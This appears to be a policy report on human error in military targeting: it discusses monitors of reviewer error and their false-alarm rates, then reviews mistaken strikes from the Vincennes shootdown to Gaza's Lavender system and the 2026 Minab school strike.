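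Using the test to exclude people from a job would also be harder to justify than offering everyone the training. If test scores had a correlation of 0.3 with the number of civilians a person shot, they would account for only 9 per cent of the variation in that number. A force that excluded the lowest scorers would therefore reject many people who would have performed well and keep some who would perform badly.

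### Cases that people find difficult

A force can also try to predict which cases will be hard for any reviewer. Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained a model to predict, from a photograph of the retina, how much doctors would disagree when diagnosing eye disease caused by diabetes. This worked better than training a model to make the diagnosis and then using its uncertainty to predict disagreement. A hospital could send the photographs with the highest predicted disagreement to a second doctor.

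A model of human disagreement directly estimates how difficult people will find a case. This differs from referring cases when the machine is uncertain, as in the fact-checking experiment, because a machine may have high confidence on a case that people find confusing, or low confidence on one that any experienced analyst would recognise.

Disagreement among reviewers is an imperfect sign of error, because they may all agree that a building is a weapons factory when it is a bakery. A model needs past cases with known answers to predict that kind of mistake. Chess provides them, since computers have worked out the best possible result for every position with only a few pieces left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used millions of recorded games to predict when players would make a mistake in such positions. The difficulty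 of the position was a much better predictor than the player's skill or the time available.

If the same is true of targeting, a model that predicts mistakes from the contents of the target folder might be more useful than a sensor on the reviewer. It could learn which combinations of image age, number of independent sources and building type had led to mistakes. Armed forces have few past cases with known answers for it to learn from. They could use training folders with planted errors instead, but the model would then learn to predict reviewers' mistakes only on the kinds of error the trainers had thought of.

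### How many alarms would be right

The value of a warning depends on how often people err, whichever method produces it. In McGuire and Moshfeghi's test, half of the windows contained an error. Suppose instead that reviewers make 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and that a monitor has 88 per cent sensitivity and 88 per cent specificity. It would flag 88 per cent of the 20 errors (about 18) and 12 per cent of the 980 correct decisions (about 118), so only 13 per cent of its alarms would be right.

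| In 1,000 decisions | 20 errors, 88% specificity | 20 errors, 99% specificity | 1 error, 88% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 18 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 118 | 10 | 120 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 64% | 0.7% |

These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of such a monitor on targeting staff. They also depend on the monitor raising at most one alarm per decision. A classifier that makes a judgement every second would make 3,600 in an hour's review and, at the same specificity, raise more than 400 false alarms. Designers would therefore have to combine many judgements into one warning and test the accuracy of that warning separately.

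A monitor whose alarms are usually wrong can still help direct a second reviewer's time. Suppose this reviewer catches nine in ten of the errors in the decisions they review. Reviewing the 135 flagged decisions would catch about 16 of the 20 errors, whereas reviewing 135 decisions at random would catch two or three. Reviewing all 1,000 would catch 18 but take more than seven times as long.

### Lapses and false beliefs

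The calculation assumes that a monitor detects every kind of error equally well. The main objection to physiological monitoring is that it may detect lapses of attention but miss mistakes made by someone who is alert and careful. An analyst who believes a false database entry has no reason to hesitate. According to press accounts, reviewers had high confidence in the target before the Minab strike.

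Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors are lapses and 10 are confident false beliefs. The monitor flags 88 per cent of the lapses but only 12 per cent of the false beliefs, the same rate at which it flags correct decisions. It then catches about 10 errors instead of 18, and fewer than 8 per cent of its alarms are right. Nine of the ten errors it misses are false beliefs.

An eye-tracking experiment seems to support the objection. *Visualizing Eye-Tracking Dynamics for Predicting Human Error in Virtual Reality* (Ghahremani, Niknam and colleagues, 2026) describes one woman who solved multiplication problems in a virtual-reality headset over 18 months, with 15 seconds for each. She answered 15,217 correctly, got 1,026 wrong and gave no response to 1,100. The researchers trained models on the last quarter-second of eye data from each problem. The model with the best overall accuracy found 90 per cent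 of the missed responses but only 10 per cent of the wrong answers. Another found 36 per cent of the wrong answers but made more mistakes elsewhere.

The researchers suggest that her eyes behaved alike before right and wrong answers because she was confident in both. But this is a weak test of false belief, because many of the wrong answers were slips, such as 468 instead of 668, and Ghahremani and colleagues attribute most of her errors to lapses of attention. The models therefore failed on many errors of the kind monitors are supposed to catch. Their success with missed responses is also less impressive than it sounds, because the last quarter-second came as time ran out in those cases and as she prepared to answer in the others. The models may have learned to tell someone who was still calculating from someone who had finished.

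Ganitano's method looks for low confidence, so it would miss a confident mistake even if it worked perfectly. When a person presses the wrong key and notices the slip, the brain signals that follow typically appear within half a second, but a reviewer who has seen nothing that contradicts the folder has no reason to notice a mistake. SPAR-H counts inappropriate overconfidence as a form of reduced fitness for duty, but someone must first recognise that the confidence is misplaced.

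Models of case difficulty are the most promising of the four methods for predicting errors caused by false beliefs, because they use the contents of the target folder. A ten-year-old record with one source is a warning sign even when the reviewer feels sure. But a model that uses the same database as the reviewer can rely on the same false entry, and a recent date on a record may only mean that someone copied the old description.

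### What an alarm should set off

An alarm could trigger a pause, a review by another person or a rest, depending on the likely cause. If the reviewer has skipped the image date, a prompt to look at it may be enough. If the folder resembles others that people have misjudged, a second reviewer should examine it without seeing the first verdict. A tired reviewer needs to stop work, since a short pause will not make up for lost sleep. Whoever takes over should recheck the tired reviewer's recent approvals.

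False alarms take up time, which limits how long the response to each alarm can be. In the example with 135 alarms, a two-minute pause for each would take four and a half hours in total, and a two-hour review of each would take 270 hours. A force could therefore set a low threshold for a short pause and a higher one for a full review.

The alarm is a reason to doubt the operator's decision, whether that was to approve or to reject. It should not be used to determine whether the building is a target. For a planned strike, approval can wait until someone has done the extra check. If troops are under fire, waiting may lead to deaths, so a force would need to decide in advance who can proceed despite an alarm.

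People may also start to ignore the alarms. When seven out of eight are false, dismissing any one of them is usually correct, but ignoring them all defeats the purpose of the system. The absence of an alarm can also give false reassurance, as it can with image software. In the example with false beliefs, about ten errors would pass without an alarm.

### Gaming, privacy and blame

A unit under pressure to approve targets could manipulate most of these methods. In SPAR-H, an analyst who lacks information about a condition enters "insufficient information", which affects the calculation the same way as normal conditions, so a command could lower its calculated error rate by not recording how long its staff had been awake. Reviewers could learn to glance at the image date without reading it, or raise their scores on a response-inhibition test through practice without becoming any safer with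 a weapon. Brain signals are harder to fake, but a loose sensor may produce no usable data, so the system should treat a missing reading as a fault.

Physiological data can also reveal things unrelated to a target, such as poor sleep, illness or the effects of medication. Ratwani and Trafton note that a computer monitor with built-in cameras can track a user's eyes without attaching anything to them. That makes monitoring easier to introduce and to forget about. Staff who think the readings will affect their promotion have a reason to resist the system or hide their fatigue. A force could reduce this problem by using the readings only to trigger checks, deleting the raw data soon afterwards and keeping the results out of personnel files.

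Deleting everything would make it impossible to investigate a wrongful strike, so the force would still need to keep a record of each alarm and the response to it. After civilians have died, an ignored alarm can look like proof of negligence. In a court that accepts recklessness as criminal intent, a prosecutor might argue that the alarm had made the reviewer aware of the risk. An investigator would need to know how many similar alarms had been false, and whether the reviewer had the time and authority to act on this one. If a commander had given an inexperienced reviewer one night to review twenty folders, the SPAR-H ratings would be evidence about the commander's decision as well as the reviewer's.

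## How time-pressed strike decisions have failed

Investigators have reconstructed several mistaken attacks closely enough to show what evidence there was against the strike, who had it and where it stopped being passed on. The people involved had between about a minute and eight hours to decide. In most cases, the correct information was available from a person or an instrument before anyone fired.

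### An airliner that fitted the expected attack

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two of the cruiser's missiles hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

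| | What crew members reported or remembered | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Iranian F-14 fighter, sending a military code | Only a code that any aircraft can send |
| Altitude at firing | About 7,800 feet and descending | Over 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Route | Veering into an attack position | Inside its air corridor, about 3 miles off the centre line |

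The false identity probably came from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft returns. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The operator saw a code associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

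The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and US commanders had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A petty officer who tracked aircraft became convinced that this was the attack, and called out a falling altitude while his own display showed a rising one. Fogarty, advised by two navy medical specialists, called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of evidence to fit an expected event. He also allowed for simpler explanations, such as the petty officer reading out the range and others hearing it as altitude. A supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell.

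The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it on the gunboats. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. Rogers relied on his senior air-defence adviser, who passed on the petty officer's reports without looking at the console in front of him. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had put a less experienced officer in the post whose holder would normally have checked such reports, so that he could have this adviser beside him.

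One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, and the engagement went on. About 18 miles away, two men on the frigate Sides judged the contact to be an airliner. They said they told a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides separately decided the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The investigators' timeline shows no message from the Sides passing these judgements to the Vincennes.

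Rogers also asked his superior's headquarters to approve the attack. It did, on condition that he warn the aircraft first. Headquarters had no live data link and could not check what he said, so this second approval relied entirely on his crew's mistaken information.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that a correct reading would probably not have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, ignoring warnings, and could have attacked from its real height. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that a captain who had relied only on Aegis might not have fired. Rogers had held his fire earlier, at 20 miles, because his sensors had detected no fighter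 radar, which suggests that contrary evidence could influence him.

Fogarty found no negligence. He recommended considering an altitude reading on the large shared displays, making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft, strengthening the air-defence post and training crews to pick out airliners among attackers. Crowe added that crews cannot double-check every report in battle, but that a senior officer should confirm those that change the assessment just before firing.

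The false account of the shootdown might have survived without the recordings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The Vincennes' crew had reported a descending F-14 to their superiors later on the day of the shootdown.

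### Aircraft that the software took for missiles

In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews trusted a computer that had misidentified two friendly aircraft, and their batteries destroyed both. The batteries had been deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles. One aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March with two men on board. The other was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the system had classified one of the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

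According to the British accident summary, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from a US military news service, reports Central Command's conclusion that the aircraft's IFF transponder had failed and that the crew had followed its procedures. The British Ministry of Defence, as relayed by The Register (2004), put more emphasis on the battery, saying that its inexperienced troops relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. These explanations are compatible, since the failed transponder removed one sign that the aircraft was friendly and the crew had no good alternative way to identify it.

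Other units may have known where friendly aircraft were, but the batteries had no dependable way to receive that information. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" and that its connection to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. IFF had also performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

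Automatic operation was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board's public summary describes Patriot engaging eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

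The board recommended repairing IFF, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more data between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. Greater control carries a risk, because the automatic mode was designed for heavy missile attacks in which people might react too slowly. The board also judged that Patriot had succeeded in eight of its nine engagements against missiles, its main job, and probably in the ninth. The experiments on automation bias suggest that operators with more control would still need something to check the computer against.

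### Expectation and faulty equipment on the Gettysburg

The 2024 shooting-down of a US Navy F/A-18 combined features of the Vincennes and Patriot cases. On the night of 21–22 December, the cruiser Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthis. The cruiser mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser fired on two jets within about a minute and also targeted a third. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

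The crew of the USS Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed and had labelled the two jets "unknown". Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and its data link with other units were working, when both had been failing for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and those on watch did not know IFF was down. They could therefore take the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's air operation.

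The group's staff first learned of the problem from its military lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Other calls to stop went unheard or ignored. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy cited a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

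Investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes. In 1988 Fogarty considered what Rogers had been told and found that he had acted prudently. The later investigators considered everything available to the Gettysburg's captain, including faults he could have understood and reduced, and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". By the 1988 standard, a captain who acts on a false report may look blameless even if he could have reduced the faults that produced it.

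The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. It redacted many of the investigators' conclusions, so the public version of their report is better for comparing the sequence of events than for comparing individual responsibility.

### Children who became "possible children"

The attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010 was much slower. Three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians were on the road several miles from a team of US special forces and Afghan soldiers. A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles on video and passed information to the team's air controller, who advised the ground commander. Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages.

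Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the investigation record, follows one message through this chain. Shortly after 5.30 a.m., the controller stressed that he needed positive identification before a strike, and the ground commander chose to wait. At 5.38 the screeners reported two children beside one vehicle. A member of the drone crew had complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not a rifle, and another said he had not seen two children. The pilot then told the controller that the screeners were reporting a "possible rifle" and "two possible children".

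The pilot later told Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, that he said "possible" when the crew was unsure of a screener's report. His caution was understandable, since reporting a doubtful sighting as certain can also mislead, but he attributed the crew's doubt to the screeners. The controller therefore could not tell that the screeners, who were assigned to study the images, had made a firm report and that the crew doubted it. The pilot could have made this clear by passing on the screeners' exact words and then adding the crew's opinion.

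Extra observers did not solve the problem. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, a book extract, describes a screening team with a coordinator, two screeners and two video analysts, one of whom watched while the other typed. The Florida unit then doubled every position to get "more eyes on the mission", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes*. The extra people could help the team see better, but its conclusions still reached troops on the ground through the same sceptical crew.

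Helicopters eventually attacked the convoy, killing as many as 23 civilians. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, and that nearly 12 hours passed before anyone reported the civilian casualties.

McHale found that the ground commander had patiently let events develop for several hours. In the findings released through DVIDS, he blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reporting that ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not hostile. He also blamed the command posts, which had time to examine the evidence independently but did not give the commander the analysis he needed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that General McChrystal punished six officers, ordered a review of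 counterinsurgency training and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew further.

### The right coordinates and the wrong building

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The intended target was a nearby government building that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given US forces its location.

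US Central Command's investigation describes several failures in succession. The crew had taken off early to help troops on the ground, without a full briefing or the no-strike list in the aircraft's system. Equipment then failed, so the aircraft could not send video or exchange electronic messages. After a missile threat, the gunship moved farther from the city, which made its targeting system less accurate. When the crew entered the correct coordinates for the government building, the sensors pointed at an open field. The crew searched for a large building that matched a verbal description and settled on the hospital.

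The description came from Afghan forces through a US controller, who could not see either building. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the coordinates pointed to the correct building. But the crew kept relying on the description, even though it had also seen no hostile activity at the hospital. The crew had more time than in a missile engagement, and could search, discuss the description and change position before it fired.

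Headquarters had one more chance to prevent the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. Staff at Bagram airbase had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital. Twelve minutes into the attack, MSF telephoned to say its hospital was under fire. Commanders took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

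Central Command disciplined 16 people. The remedies included loading maps and no-strike lists into aircraft before take-off, so that crews would still have them if communications failed. MSF objected to the military investigating itself and called for an independent inquiry.

### Eight hours of confirming the same story

Of these cases, the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 followed the longest period of observation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. They followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. The strike killed its driver, the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

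Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law. He attributed the mistake to execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The people in the strike cell misread several ordinary acts, including the loading of the car. They could watch from several angles and still make the same mistake because they all started from the same assumption.

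A hypothetical example can show why more observation did not help. Suppose that observers initually put the chance that a driver is a bomber at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. They then see him do five things that an aid worker would do just as often as a bomber. These acts are not evidence either way, so the chance should stay at 10 per cent. But if the observers treat each act as twice as likely for a bomber, they will double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or a 78 per cent chance.

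Some evidence contradicted the prevailing interpretation. Said found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though a viewer would have had to be looking for one. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as a "red team" to challenge the prevailing interpretation. He also recommended better sharing of information during an operation and a review of how forces check for civilians before they fire.

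### Which safeguard could have interrupted each case

The entries in this table are counterfactual judgements that the investigators did not test. A safeguard that could have given a warning might still have failed to stop the attack.

| Case | Independent reviewer | Image software | Operator-error alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Possible, if someone had checked the altitude display | No useful image | Possible, as a prompt to look at the altitude |
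| Patriot | Possible, with access to other units' aircraft tracks | No useful image | Unlikely |
| Gettysburg | Possible, if able to stop firing at once | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Uruzgan | Likely, with a direct line to the ground commander | Possible, as an alert for children | Weak |
| Kunduz | Likely, if someone had compared the coordinates with the list | Weak | Possible, as a prompt to resolve the mismatch |
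| Kabul | Likely, if the reviewer had not known the suspected plot | Possible, as an alert for the child | Unlikely |

Independent review looks most useful in the three attacks on ground targets, where people had more time, but each would have needed a different form of it. In Uruzgan, reviewers were already in place and had reported the children, but they needed a way to reach the commander without going through the drone crew. In Kunduz, a reviewer would have needed only the coordinates and an up-to-date no-strike list. In Kabul, a second analyst would have needed to watch the video before hearing about the suspected plot, because an analyst who already knew about it would probably have seen the same plot.

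The crew of the Vincennes had no time to convene anyone, but a second person could have read the altitude aloud from a display in a few seconds. Whether that would have been enough depends on whether Crowe or Crist was right.

Image classification software would have helped little in the three air-defence cases, because the crews worked mainly from radar tracks and codes. Simpler software might have helped more, by comparing the spoken altitude with the radar reading on the Vincennes or by displaying a prominent warning on the Gettysburg that IFF was unreliable. In Kunduz, automatically checking the radioed coordinates against the no-strike list would have been more dependable than searching for emblems, which the crew reported it could not see at night. Someone at headquarters would still have had to enter the coordinates, because the aircraft's data link had failed.

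In Kabul, an alert about the child could have come about two minutes before the launch, probably early enough to pause the strike if someone had believed it. In Uruzgan, a similar alert might have gone to the same crew that doubted the screeners, so sending it directly to the ground commander would have mattered as much as its accuracy.

Operator-error alarms have the weakest case. A stress monitor would probably have sounded for half the crew of the Vincennes during the gun battle, without showing whose report was false. The Patriot crew was following its training and the observers in Kabul were confident, so a monitor would probably have missed both errors. Prompts based on where a person looks, like those Ratwani and Trafton tested on computer tasks, are more promising. The adviser on the Vincennes failed to look at a number that would have shown he was wrong. A system that detected this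 could have prompted him to check the number, but he might still not have believed it.

### What disasters cannot show about reviewers

These cases were selected because they were failures, so they cannot show how often reviewers prevent harm. The shares of harmful strikes discussed earlier have the same limitation.

Suppose reviewers face 200 mistaken attacks and stop 190 of them. Investigators will examine the ten that went ahead and find that the reviewers failed in all ten. If the reviewers had stopped only 100, investigators would examine the other 100 and again find a failure rate of 100 per cent, even though the reviewers had stopped half of the mistaken attacks instead of 95 per cent.

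The same records also include decisions that did not end in disaster. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf area in 1988, and the day before the Vincennes fired, another US warship had warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The Register reports that a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once burst in on a crew, shouting "Don't shoot!" Such episodes may appear in an anecdote or a single line of a timeline, but they are rarely investigated separately.

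Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer. An investigator who knows that a car contained an aid worker can replay the video until the child is obvious. The operator saw the same frames once, among hours of other footage. A reviewer working in real time would therefore have noticed less than the investigator did, though this does not excuse the operator.

An inquiry into whether each person followed the rules may miss a fault in the rules themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its procedures, but those procedures suited a war with many more enemy missiles and far fewer friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board had to look beyond the crew to explain this mismatch. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) uses two internal investigations of the Uruzgan attack to criticise the argument that civilian harm is acceptable whenever the use of force complies with existing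 law. Holder argues that this view is detached from how armed forces achieve compliance in practice.

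## Approving machine-assisted target lists at volume: Gaza and Minab

The drone crew in Uruzgan and the strike cell in Kabul each had one suspicion to test. In Gaza from October 2023, and at the start of the war on Iran in February 2026, staffs had to work through hundreds or thousands of targets on lists that software helped compile or rank. Any extra time a reviewer spent on one target left less for the others.

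### How the Gospel and Lavender proposed targets

The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack and another, Lavender, to mark people. *‘The Gospel’* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, the Guardian, 2023) collects official descriptions of the Gospel system. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, had said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new software produced 100 in a day. According to the military's website, the aim was a complete match between the software's recommendation and a person's identification. A high match rate would be reassuring only if analysts made their identification before they saw the recommendation.

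The main account of Lavender is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a process with four steps:

1. Lavender learned which features known militants tended to share, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with another militant or changing phones every few months.
2. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
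3. Officers chose a cut-off and treated people above it as suspects. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.
4. After a human check, a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted staff when a marked man entered his family's home, where aircraft often bombed him.

According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender's classifications were right about 90 per cent of the time. The military then approved its widespread use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. But the rate applies only to the cut-off in use when staff took the sample, and a lower cut-off brings in more civilians. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, whose phone habits could then look like signs of membership. Lavender also marked relatives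 of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would remove a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker.

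The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025), a senior Israeli intelligence official said that a person was always involved and that the tools produced targets faster without reducing accuracy.

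Both accounts may be accurate, because a rule can require an independent examination that a tired officer finishes in 20 seconds, and units may have worked differently. Abraham's sources had first-hand knowledge but were few and anonymous. The official had a wider view but an obvious interest in defending the system. Records of how many names reviewers rejected would be better evidence than either account. For example, if one name in ten was wrong and reviewers rejected only one in 100, they caught at most a tenth of the mistakes.

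### Looser limits on civilian deaths

Many civilians in Gaza could have died even if every name on the list had been correct. The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) describes an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel. The order allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, even when the targets were ordinary fighters. In earlier wars, officers could approve most strikes only if they concluded that no civilians would be hurt. Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant and said commanders had accepted more than 100 for some senior ones.

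The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed, but said its forces had followed the law. It also argued that Hamas operated among civilians. In November 2023 it halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, but the new limit was still far above the pre-war norm.

A hypothetical example can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of classification errors. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes on people whom software has marked. Ten per cent of those people are civilians, and each strike kills its target and an average of five bystanders.

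| | Civilians wrongly marked and killed | Bystanders killed | Total civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% marked wrongly, 5 bystanders per strike | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| No one marked wrongly, 5 bystanders per strike | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 10% marked wrongly, 1 bystander per strike | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Perfect classification would cancel 100 strikes and prevent 600 deaths, or 12 per cent of the total. Stricter rules that cut the average number of bystanders to one would prevent 4,000 deaths. In practice, such rules would also cancel or delay many strikes and let more fighters survive, which a government has to weigh against the lives saved.

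The rules also make each classification error deadlier. When a force waits to strike until a man is at home, and he was wrongly listed, the strike can kill his family as well. In the example, each mistake kills six people instead of one.

### A school recorded as a naval base

In Minab, the error was in a database entry. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

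Anyone can check the satellite images of the school, but the evidence about decisions inside the US military comes almost entirely from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, The New York Times and a few other outlets. Much of the remaining coverage repeats those outlets' reports. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* both summarise the Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

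The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates it to 2015, with separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was labelled on Google Maps.

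Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the school may still have had links to the IRGC's navy. Neither point would make the building a lawful target, because a school next to a base, or even inside one, keeps its protection unless the enemy uses it for military purposes. UN investigators found no evidence of such use.

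### The remark that never reached the target list

A US intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in 2019 noted changes at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, and it never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

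Unnamed sources disagree about how much the analyst understood. Bloomberg's sources mention "changes", while an earlier New York Times report said that an analyst had thought the building looked like a school and had told one other person. If the analyst mentioned only new walls, someone still had to work out what they meant, whereas a remark that identified a school only had to be passed on.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, said in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. Staff who checked the Minab entry against the no-strike list would therefore have been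 comparing information from the same database, and would probably have found no conflict.

Keeping every entry current would take a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US staff set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. This helps to explain why nobody corrected the entry in peacetime, but it is a weaker excuse for putting the site on the target list for the first day of a war without checking it again.

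Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that was seven years old. The Free Press Journal reports that these images did not show the school, but images from 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground. Either the images were older than reported, or they were too poor to show these details, or the people who looked at them saw a walled building and did not recognise it as a school. A newer photograph would have solved the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

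Seven years also far exceeds the 180-day age limit for damage-estimate images in the published 2015 rules. The current rules may differ, and staff may have used separate images for the damage estimate. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command.

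### Three days for a thousand targets

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them. The New Indian Express reported that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. According to the Slovenian summary, such work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

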